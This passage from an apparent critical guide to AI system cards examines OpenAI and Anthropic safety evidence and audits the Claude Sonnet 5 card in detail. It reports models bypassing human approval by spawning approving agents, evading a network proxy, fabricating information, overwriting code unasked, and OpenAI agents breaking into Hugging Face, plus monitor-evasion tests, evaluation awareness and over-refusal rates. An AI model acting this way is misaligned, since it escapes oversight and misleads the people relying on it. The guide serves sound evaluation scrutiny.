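The forecasts were closer to reality, but all four were too low. If the 0.056% for GPT-5.5 were off by the same factor as the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4, the true rate would be about 0.1%. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where a real rate changed by at least half. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall. The largest error was 21-fold, in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending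 to search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, some of which they have since fixed. For now, an estimate like this is useful for judging whether a failure happens once in a thousand replies or once in a hundred thousand, but not for detecting a 20% improvement.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method, which replaces OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers tested this version, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

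### Weighting failures by how often people ask

If a card reports only failures on chosen prompts, a reader can still make a crude estimate of how often harmful answers occur. Yu and colleagues propose this formula:

Exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category, and exposure is the estimated share of all queries that lead to a harmful answer. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model included here only to show the arithmetic. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat. For sexual content, the refusal rate is 0.848 and the prevalence is 0.0593, so the exposure is (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593, or about 0.0090.

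| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed exposure | Recomputed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed results don't follow from the formula. They rank violence and extremism first, with almost ten times the exposure of sexual content, but recalculation ranks sexual content first, with about six times the exposure of violence and extremism. The two rows probably got mixed up, because Yu and colleagues give refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence in their appendix. With those rates, the exposure is 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence and extremism, so sexual content still ranks first.

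The calculation shows that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of exposure. The model failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as self-harm requests, but the estimated exposure from sexual requests is about 800 times as high.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 allow a rough check of the formula. For sexual content, multiplying the 6.7% failure rate by WildChat's prevalence gives about 400 violations per 100,000 replies, nearly four times the measured rate of 110. For hate, the same calculation gives 8, about a fifth of the measured rate of 39. Errors like these aren't surprising, since the hard prompts are unlike ordinary requests, WildChat's users were not today's users, and the two sources define their categories differently. Errors of this size could change which of two categories ranks higher if their estimates differ sixfold, but probably not if they differ 800-fold.

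The formula also treats every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. But a good answer to a question about self-harm is often not a refusal, so a reader should use the rate of harmful answers instead if the card provides it.

### Adding severity

Self-harm ranks last by exposure, at about one query in 90,000. But a bad reply to a suicidal person could contribute to a death, while many people who receive a forbidden erotic story come to no harm. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the failure rate and prevalence by a third factor, severity.

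One estimate, based on GPT-4 Turbo, puts the cost of copyright violations at about $14,000 a year for a service with 1,000 daily users. The service handles about 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of real queries look like jailbreaks, and the estimate uses that figure because the share that also concern copyright is unknown. The model failed on 0.6% of copyright requests that used a jailbreak. Roughly 0.2% of complaints lead to a lawsuit, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives the annual cost.

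That figure depends heavily on the last factor. With an award of $2.9 million, near the top of the range in American cases from 2011 to 2020, the annual cost would be about $1.3 million. The "typical" award is also misleading, because it is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, a few enormous awards raise the average to about 13 times the typical award. Yu and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, and readers should treat any similar estimate the same way.

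The harm also depends on how many people use the product. In the adolescent mental health benchmark described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same failure rate in the suicide-attempt scenarios. But Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as great, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude only 3%. This harm was estimated, not observed, and the difference doesn't mean that either model is safer. Models with the same score can still need very different precautions when one reaches many more people.

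Multiplying probability by harm works poorly for rare catastrophes. If a new pathogen could kill a million people, and the chance that a model enables one is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a million a year, the expected toll is between one and a thousand deaths a year. The result depends mostly on a guess about the probability. Past traffic can't provide a better estimate either. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears at all is about 10%. They suggest sampling more of the dangerous conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that doesn't help if a new model enables a kind of attack that nobody tried with the old one.

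Using prevalence also means assuming that requests arrive at a steady rate. But a terrorist group can try hundreds of phrasings until one works, and a single success may be enough.

### What a rule-out can establish

For catastrophic harms, developers tend to use rule-outs, in which they infer that a model is not dangerous because it fails a test that a dangerous model would pass. How much the result shows also depends on how many harmless models would pass.

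Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. If only 20% of harmless models pass, a failure lowers the chance of danger to 0.7% and a pass raises it to 35%. If models improve and 95% of harmless ones pass too, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. The test then provides no evidence, and the reader has to rely on the original reasons for the 10% estimate.

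Anthropic reached this point with most of its automated biology tests for Claude Opus 4.6. One test asks about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic would expect a model that did badly to be unable to help design novel biological weapons. But it doesn't know what score should count as a pass, so it doesn't treat the test as strong evidence for ruling out that ability.

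A model's failure on a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have passed. OpenAI has a fairly good case for this in cybersecurity. Its Critical threshold includes the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for such weaknesses in widely used software, including web browsers, in runs that lasted days and used a lot of computing power. The model found some promising bugs but never turned one into a complete attack. This task is close to what the threshold describes, so a model above the threshold would probably have succeeded. The remaining doubt is whether OpenAI tested the model thoroughly enough, since it doesn't say how many projects or runs it used and describes all its capability results as a lower bound.

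Developers can also change their thresholds. In earlier rounds of the virology trial from the previous section, Anthropic regarded an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important sign of growing ability. It has since lowered the limit to 1.8, saying that this better represents the obstacles people face when they turn a protocol into laboratory work. The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 failures. But Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which is close to the old limit but far from the new one. The new limit may be better, but readers should still check older cards for such changes, because no model will cross a limit that the developer keeps lowering as models approach it.

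### A decision based on 16 employees

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative judgement and a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace such a researcher after three months of improvements to the model's tools.

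Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the other five had also given conflicting answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement.

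Following up on inconsistent answers is reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who said no, some of whom may have misread the question in the other direction. Employees may also find it hard to defend an inconvenient answer when their employer asks about it. It would have been fairer to question everyone, or to have an outsider ask the follow-up questions without knowing the first answers. Even a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six employees disagreeing.

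Survey results also depend on who takes part. Previous surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this time Anthropic deliberately included staff from general research and infrastructure roles. It worried that heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, though it also recognised that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. The median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%, lower than in previous surveys, but that comparison is almost useless because the participants changed.

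Anthropic set no threshold for the survey, though it expected a model with this ability to get many positive answers across most kinds of work. A threshold set in advance would help only if it was strict enough. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had required that most participants think the model couldn't replace a junior researcher and that most put the productivity gain below threefold. The first requirement would still have been met if a quarter of the participants had said the model could replace a junior researcher, even though their answers would have been considerable evidence that it could.

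Participants also described weaknesses in the model, such as losing track of large codebases and failing to revise plans in light of new information. But the kernel test from the previous section suggested that better tools could bring out more ability. Anthropic calls the rule-out more tenuous than for any previous model and expects that near-future models could cross the threshold.

Anthropic also prepared for the possibility that it was wrong. For models above the threshold, its policy requires a certain level of security and a written case that it has addressed the risks from misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 already had that level of security, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's launch. Relying on weak evidence that a model is below the threshold does much less damage if the developer takes the precautions anyway, so readers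 should always check whether the verdict changed the precautions.

### Whether the reports support their claims

The first section mentioned a 2025 complaint that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. According to the same complaint, they rarely say what result would change their minds and make too little effort to bring out their models' abilities, and outsiders can't tell how much this lowers the scores. When Google DeepMind recalculated one score on an AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

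The 2026 cards address part of this complaint. OpenAI gives reference scores for most of its biology tests of GPT-5.5 and sometimes explains them. For example, it would start to worry if the model could pick out a working protein half the time, because an experiment has many steps and one unreliable step can ruin it. OpenAI also makes a more modest claim in biology, since it already treats the model as highly capable there and applies the corresponding safeguards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic states which evidence its verdict rests on and how weak that evidence is. Neither company is this clear about every risk.

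The weakest case in the GPT-5.5 card concerns AI self-improvement. OpenAI's High threshold is the equivalent of a good mid-career research engineer, and OpenAI says that four tests allow it to rule out that GPT-5.5 has reached this level. The card sets no pass mark for any of them, so it's unclear what score would have counted as High. In one test, GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5% on real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In another, no model in the comparison solved more than 5.8% of 20 problems, each of which had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day. A mid-career engineer working alone might fail most of these problems too, so a low score may not show that the model is below the threshold.

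Anthropic's scaling policy has no formal cybersecurity threshold, so no score could have crossed one. The complaint therefore still holds for these parts of both cards, though companies now explain themselves better than in 2025.

A conclusion can be right even when the card's evidence for it is weak. A reader might accept that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, given that it was a modest step up from Opus 4.5. None of the 16 employees rated that step as larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Outside measurements, such as METR's time horizons, can make the reader more confident. But someone who had only the card's test results should be much less sure.

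An argument from similarity also fails when a model improves suddenly. In the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos Preview completed a full attack about 60 times as often as Opus 4.7. A reader who trusts a verdict because the new model resembles the old one needs to check that resemblance for every new release.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

A reader can test a safety claim by comparing it with what the evidence in the card alone would justify.

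| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Fewer failures on the same hard prompts, by more than the margin of error | "Failed fewer of these prompts than its predecessor" |
| Real conversations with regenerated replies | "We expect about this share of replies to break our policy if people's use stays similar" |
| Real replies graded after release | "About this share of replies broke our policy in this period" |
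| Failure rate, prevalence and severity, each with a range | "The expected harm is probably of this order" |
| A pass on a rule-out test | "This test can no longer rule out the ability" |
| Expert judgement or a staff survey | "We judge that the model is below the threshold, and this is what would change our minds" |
| Failure, after strong elicitation, on a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass | "Below the threshold" |

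By this standard, OpenAI's statement that it can rule out High capability in self-improvement is too strong, and "we judge" would fit its four tests better. Anthropic uses both kinds of wording. In the conclusions near the start of its card, it states that Opus 4.6 does not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but about 170 pages later, in the detailed section on autonomy, it describes "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". The second description fits the evidence better.

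## A full check of one system card

The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, is about 145 pages long. The model is cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models and less capable than the Opus and Mythos models on almost every test. The card is useful to check because Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 less than its leading models and took some conclusions from those models' cards.

In the card, Anthropic claims that Sonnet 5 is more robust to misuse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but less robust than more capable recent models (section 6.1.2). The card also covers misaligned actions, in which a model pursues something its developer and users did not intend. Anthropic puts the risk of significant harm from such actions by its models at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" (section 2.4.3).

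### Whether Sonnet 5 is harder to misuse

The misuse claim comes from an automated audit in which one AI model probes Sonnet 5 in simulated scenarios and another scores its behaviour. The card has several other tests of misuse, and they don't all point the same way:

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered harmfully, API | 2.29% | 3.35% |
| Harmful requests answered harmfully, claude.ai | 1.71% | 0.80% |
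| Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | 0.99% | 1.54% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 76.60% | 92.37% |
| Malicious computer tasks refused | 84.82% | 84.68% |

The first two rows differ because Anthropic's own chatbot, claude.ai, gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions) that includes safety rules. Developers who use the API have to write their own system prompt. On the API, Sonnet 5 gave 46% more harmful answers than its predecessor, and the margins of error are too small for chance to explain the rise. Anthropic attributes it mainly to advice on using illegal drugs more safely, which sometimes included specific doses. That is less serious than help with weapons. On claude.ai, the rate of harmful answers fell by more than half, but the model also refused 56% more harmless requests.

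The gain on malicious coding requests looks real. Anthropic ran 61 such prompts ten times each, and even if each prompt counts only once, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The refusal rate did not change on the 112 computer tasks, which cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Sonnet 5 failed to refuse about 15% of them.

The card leaves out evidence needed to assess the biological weapons risk. Anthropic says its results are consistent with Sonnet 5 giving significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make a known weapon (2.2.6), so safety depends on filters, access controls and monitoring. The card lists these defences but gives no figure for how many dangerous requests they stop on Sonnet 5. It also describes the remaining risk of catastrophe as "low" in one place (2.1.2.2) and "very low" in another (2.2.6).

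Sonnet 5 scored 0 on three of the four hacking tests when Anthropic switched on its default filters. This shows that the filters stop undisguised benchmark tasks, but not how well they would work against someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking steps.

Sonnet 5's underlying hacking ability is less clear than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic calls it generally stronger than Sonnet 4.6 at cyber tasks (3.1.1), and it did better on three tests. But on CyberGym, the largest test, it scored 52.7% to Sonnet 4.6's 65.2%, a gap of about seven standard errors. Since Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests more often, some of its failures may have been refusals. Testing a version without harmlessness training would settle the question. Anthropic ran its biology tests partly on such a version but mentions none for the hacking tests.

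Sonnet 5's best results concern prompt injection. In a browser test with the defences off, 0.93% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, compared with 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6 and 29.7% against the more capable Mythos 5. The gap between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, which were released in the same month, is large enough to need an explanation, but the card doesn't include one. Possible explanations include better training and the use of attacks that red-teamers had written against other models.

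Per-attempt rates also understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. In the coding version, 0.31% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 7 of 40 scenarios.

The multi-turn tests come closer to real use. Anthropic's policy experts describe a persona with aims and tactics, Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user, and Sonnet 5 has to behave appropriately throughout the conversation. The results for suicide and self-harm, which is a harm to users and not misuse, show how much the product matters:

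| Model | Appropriate throughout, API | Appropriate throughout, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |

Anthropic correctly calls the drop on the API statistically insignificant, but if the 10-point margin is a 95% confidence interval, the test included only about 90 conversations and could easily miss a real decline. The reviewers also found that Sonnet 5 noticed early signs of distress about as often as its predecessor but more often gave details relevant to a suicide method later in the conversation. Anthropic had already reported regressions on this subject in Mythos 5. It relied largely on changing the claude.ai system prompt to address them and said it was working on a training fix for future models.

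Most of the misuse tests can still show a difference in performance. The exceptions include the election test, in which Sonnet 5 handled all 300 harmful and all 300 harmless requests correctly. The card also mentions tests of ambiguous requests, which are probably closer to what a careful criminal would write, but it describes the results without giving scores.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the card. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests more often than Sonnet 4.6 and gives fewer harmful answers on claude.ai. But it gives more harmful answers on the API without a system prompt, and is no better at refusing malicious computer tasks.

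### Whether the alignment risk is very low

The same audit provides most of the evidence on alignment. Anthropic ran about 1,450 scenarios twice, with a Mythos-class model as the investigator and Mythos Preview as the judge. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures and somewhat worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic made both the judge and the models it scores, and the card doesn't report how often the judge agreed with human reviewers.

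The audit covers several failures that people now report, including agents that test the limits of their access, contact outsiders without permission or take steps they can't reverse. Most scores for harmful initiative were already near the minimum, so they have little room to fall if a new model is better, though they could still rise if it is worse.

Two findings fit poorly with the risk assessment. The first is a tendency to get around human approval, which Anthropic calls "noticeably frequent" and concerning (6.4.4), though rare overall. For example, Sonnet 5 created other agents to approve its work and deleted information when it should have asked for confirmation. Section 2.4, which concludes that the risk is very low, doesn't mention this tendency.

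The second is that Sonnet 5 tried to get round a network proxy that blocked certain websites during evaluations. The risk section mentions these attempts, but only the section on monitoring (6.2.2) reports that some of them succeeded. Anthropic argues that occasional actions of this kind, taken to succeed at a task, don't reflect significant risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, also to succeed at a task. That makes Anthropic's argument harder to accept now, although Anthropic could not have known about the break-in in June and Sonnet 5's attempts were far milder.

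The best evidence for the claim comes from two tests of stealth. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it always mentioned the side task there, even when told not to. In LinuxArena, which uses realistic software environments, the monitors caught every harmful side task it completed. A model this poor at concealment would probably struggle to carry out a long deception.

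That reassurance depends partly on monitors being able to read the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's reasoning was harder to follow than that of other recent models, with compressed passages and stray words from other languages, though most of it was still intelligible. SHADE-Arena also has only 24 tasks, so even if a model succeeded at none of them, it could still succeed at about 12% of similar tasks.

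Evaluation awareness is the main weakness in the evidence. In about 6% of the audit's transcripts, Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be being tested, significantly more often than earlier models did. These transcripts generally involved the most extreme scenarios, where its behaviour matters most, so the 6% figure may understate the problem.

Anthropic also checked whether three groups of audit scenarios could be distinguished from real use, using probes of Sonnet 5's internal signals and ratings the model gave when asked directly. Scenarios built from real coding sessions were indistinguishable from real use by the probes but apparently not by the ratings, and the reverse was true of invented scenarios that ran on real software. Both methods distinguished fully simulated scenarios from real use.

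Anthropic says that Sonnet 5's awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour and probably didn't undermine the card's conclusions. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had weakened the internal signals of this awareness and rerun the tests. The Sonnet 5 card describes no such experiment, so the reader has to assume that the earlier result carries over. Monitoring of real use can't provide the missing evidence either, because Anthropic's staff had used Sonnet 5 too little outside evaluations.

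At most, this evidence supports the claim that Sonnet 5 probably adds little to the risk from Anthropic's existing models, mainly because it is less capable and bad at concealment. Judging whether the total risk is "very low" requires other documents.

### Both claims in one table

| Question | Misuse claim | Alignment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests? | Audit (6.4.1); hacking (3.2); harmful requests (4.1); agents (5.1) | Audit (6.4); pilot use (6.2); training review (6.3); stealth (6.7) |
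| How old? | Computer tasks unchanged from the previous card (5.1.2); surveillance conversations revised (4.1). Not in the card: the year of most prompt sets | SHADE-Arena set-up unchanged (6.7.1); new investigator model (6.4). Not in the card: the age of the audit scenarios |
| Under what settings? | Production filters off; results with and without the claude.ai prompt (4.1). Not in the card: number of harmful requests in 4.1 | Mostly the model itself, not finished products (6.1.1). Not in the card: full list of omitted tests |
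| Which current harms do they cover? | Hacking, influence campaigns, fraud, weapons, self-harm | Leaving authorised scope, deception, tampering with safeguards |
| What do they miss? | Not in the card: success rate of the biology filters; scores on ambiguous requests | Not in the card: a test of many separate agents that begin to cooperate |
| Can scores still move? | Mostly yes; the election test is at its limit (4.4.3) | Little room to improve on harmful initiative (6.1.2) |
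| How close to real use? | Simulated users (4.1.3); real coding tools (5.1.1) | 86 scenarios begin from real sessions (6.4); limited internal use (6.2.2) |
| Does the model recognise the tests? | Not in the card for the request and agent tests | Spoken in about 6% of audit transcripts (6.4.5); other measures disagree (6.6.1) |
| What wording fits? | "Better in some settings, worse or unchanged in others" | "We judge that it adds little to existing risk" |

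### The argument from lower capability

Several of the card's conclusions rest on the idea that a model can't be riskier than a more capable one that Anthropic has already assessed. Because Sonnet 5 doesn't advance the frontier, Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants for biological weapons (2.2.1), no staff survey on automated AI research (2.3.2), and fewer alignment tests (6.1.1). Saving effort for the most dangerous models seems sensible, but a reader who wants to check the conclusions also has to read other documents.

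For novel biological weapons, the card repeats the conclusion for Opus 4.8 because the two models have comparable abilities. Its alignment conclusion refers back to the Opus 4.8 card and an earlier risk report on Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the most capable model of the time. Anthropic continued to rely on comparisons with earlier models when it assessed Claude Opus 5, released in July. It compared that model with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz describes risk evaluations of Opus models as taking place in the shadow of Mythos.

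The first step is to check whether Sonnet 5 really is less capable. It is clearly less capable than Mythos 5. It scored lower on all five AI research tasks in the card and never produced a complete attack in the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials. Its results against the Opus models are more mixed. Sonnet 5 beat Opus 4.7 on one research task, writing a compiler, and beat both Opus models at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. On OSS-Fuzz, its highest grade was above Opus 4.8's, but it failed to score on more targets.

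Better tools could also narrow the gap. On the kernel task, Sonnet 5 achieved a 285-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 a 431-fold one, both with the standard scaffold. As described earlier, an experimental scaffold alone made a larger difference, more than doubling Opus 4.6's speed-up. The research table also contains a mistake, though it doesn't weaken Anthropic's argument. The caption states that all recent models cross the thresholds on every test but one, but Sonnet 5's forecasting error of 5.80 misses the only threshold listed for that test, which requires an error below 5.3.

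Even if Sonnet 5 is less capable, it could still pose more risk overall if it attempts harmful actions more often or people use it more widely. Suppose a weaker model attempts a harmful action twice as often as a stronger one, but each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed. The risk per use is then a fifth as high. If people use the weaker model ten times as much, it would cause twice as much harm in total.

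These numbers are invented, but the concern applies to Sonnet 5. It did somewhat worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in the alignment audit, and Anthropic released it to the general public, whereas it had restricted Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Mowshowitz accepts the argument from similar ability for Opus 5 if someone has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. The same condition should apply to Sonnet 5. Anthropic partly meets it by pointing out that the public already has access to more capable models (2.4.3), but doesn't estimate how much use a cheaper model would add.

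The argument works better for catastrophes that require skilled, hidden action over a long period than for ordinary damage, which a model can cause without unusual ability. During training, for example, Sonnet 5 overwrote a collaborator's code fix without asking.

A conclusion that a card takes from another document can also change after the card comes out. In August, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low". Its risk reports cover all the models it has at the time, so the June wording is out of date for Sonnet 5 even if the model hasn't changed.

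### What outsiders could test

Most of the tests in the card are Anthropic's own. The best outside evidence about Sonnet 5 comes from a week-long prompt injection contest that the security company Gray Swan hosted with Anthropic. Expert attackers competed for prizes without knowing which models they were attacking, which makes the comparison between models fairer. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.19% of the time, level with Opus 4.8 and compared with 3.08% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the prizes, and it chose how to report the results.

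The card lists no outside group that tested Sonnet 5's alignment. The closest thing to a review came from another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, which read a draft of the alignment section, compared it with internal discussions, and judged it a fair summary. It also noted that one passage was gentler than the internal version, and that staff had listed more regressions in narrow categories of harm than the text conveyed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, but the reviewer was its own model, and it revised its review after a staff member discussed with it what the section was meant to cover.

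The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that doesn't depend on AI companies for funding, but its published sabotage studies don't cover Sonnet 5. Souly and colleagues tested older models, and the later study included Sonnet 4.6, which sometimes continued sabotage that had already begun. That result is a reason to run the same test on Sonnet 5, but it doesn't show how Sonnet 5 would behave.

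In September, METR (2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties or to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, though a reader who saw only "tested by METR" could easily assume it had done both.

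Companies can also run their safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. This exposed differences that neither company's own results would have shown, such as the Claude models' high refusal rates on factual questions. A rival has the skill to find weaknesses and a commercial reason to look for them, but it may go easy on a company that will test its models in return. OpenAI published its results about ten months before Sonnet 5 came out, so they don't cover this model.

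Some government test results may never become public. Constantin reports that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Such tests could use dangerous material that no public benchmark can include, and could lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards. But outside readers would have to take a classified pass on trust. A developer should at least disclose which agency ran the tests, which version of the model it received, and whether the results changed the release.

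Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. These evaluators could examine training records, internal incidents and unreleased models, which they can't see through an API. METR's test of Opus 5.5 came out later that month, but METR used time-limited API access for the capability tests, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic has kept the promise. Better evidence would be named evaluators with a published list of what they can see and the right to publish without the company's approval.

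### What Anthropic had changed by September

The Opus 5.5 card, dated 22 September 2026, fills some of the gaps in the Sonnet 5 card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests. The impossible tasks are especially relevant because OpenAI's agents had concentrated on unsolved tasks before the Hugging Face breach. Sonnet 5 had also made up missing information during training to complete tasks it could not solve honestly.

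Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit has grown from about 1,450 scenarios to roughly 2,000. Opus 5.5 has the best audit scores of any model Anthropic has tested, but they aren't comparable with the scores in the June card because the scenarios have changed.

Many of the misuse tests remain, including those on harmful requests, malicious coding and influence campaigns. Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated, Opus 5.5 refused malicious coding requests least often and helped with legitimate security work most often. Readers could easily miss that result if they looked only at the record audit score. Anthropic had already announced in the Sonnet 5 card that a new benchmark would replace ART as the main comparison with other companies' models. ART is an older prompt-injection test that Claude models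 had nearly saturated. Anyone comparing prompt-injection results across the two cards would need to check that they come from the same benchmark.

### Questions to send to Anthropic

Each question below refers to a specific part of the card, so it is harder to answer with a general statement about safety. A good answer is a number, a document or "we don't know".

1. How many harmful requests did you use in section 4.1, who or what graded the answers, and how often did the grader agree with experts?
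2. Why did the CyberGym score fall from 65.2% to 52.7%? How many of the failures were refusals, and what does a version without harmlessness training score?
3. What share of dangerous biology requests, including disguised ones, do the filters stop on Sonnet 5? Is the remaining risk "low", as in section 2.1.2.2, or "very low", as in 2.2.6?
4. How often did Sonnet 5 get past the network proxy, and what did it reach? Do you still consider such actions insignificant after the events of July?
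5. How often did the model get round human approval, and why does the risk assessment in section 2.4 leave this out?
6. How did the model behave in the 86 scenarios that began from real sessions, compared with the fully simulated ones? Did you test whether its behaviour changes when you reduce its awareness of being tested?
7. Which alignment tests did you run on Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 but not on Sonnet 5?
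8. Section 6.5.1 mentions that someone flagged the second half of the training run as "unhealthy". What went wrong, and which safety results could it have affected?
9. What result would have led you to rate the alignment risk higher than "very low", and did you decide on it before testing?
10. Does the change to "low" in August apply to Sonnet 5, and will you add a note to its card?
11. Which outside groups, including government agencies, have tested Sonnet 5? What access did they have, who paid them, and could they publish without your approval?
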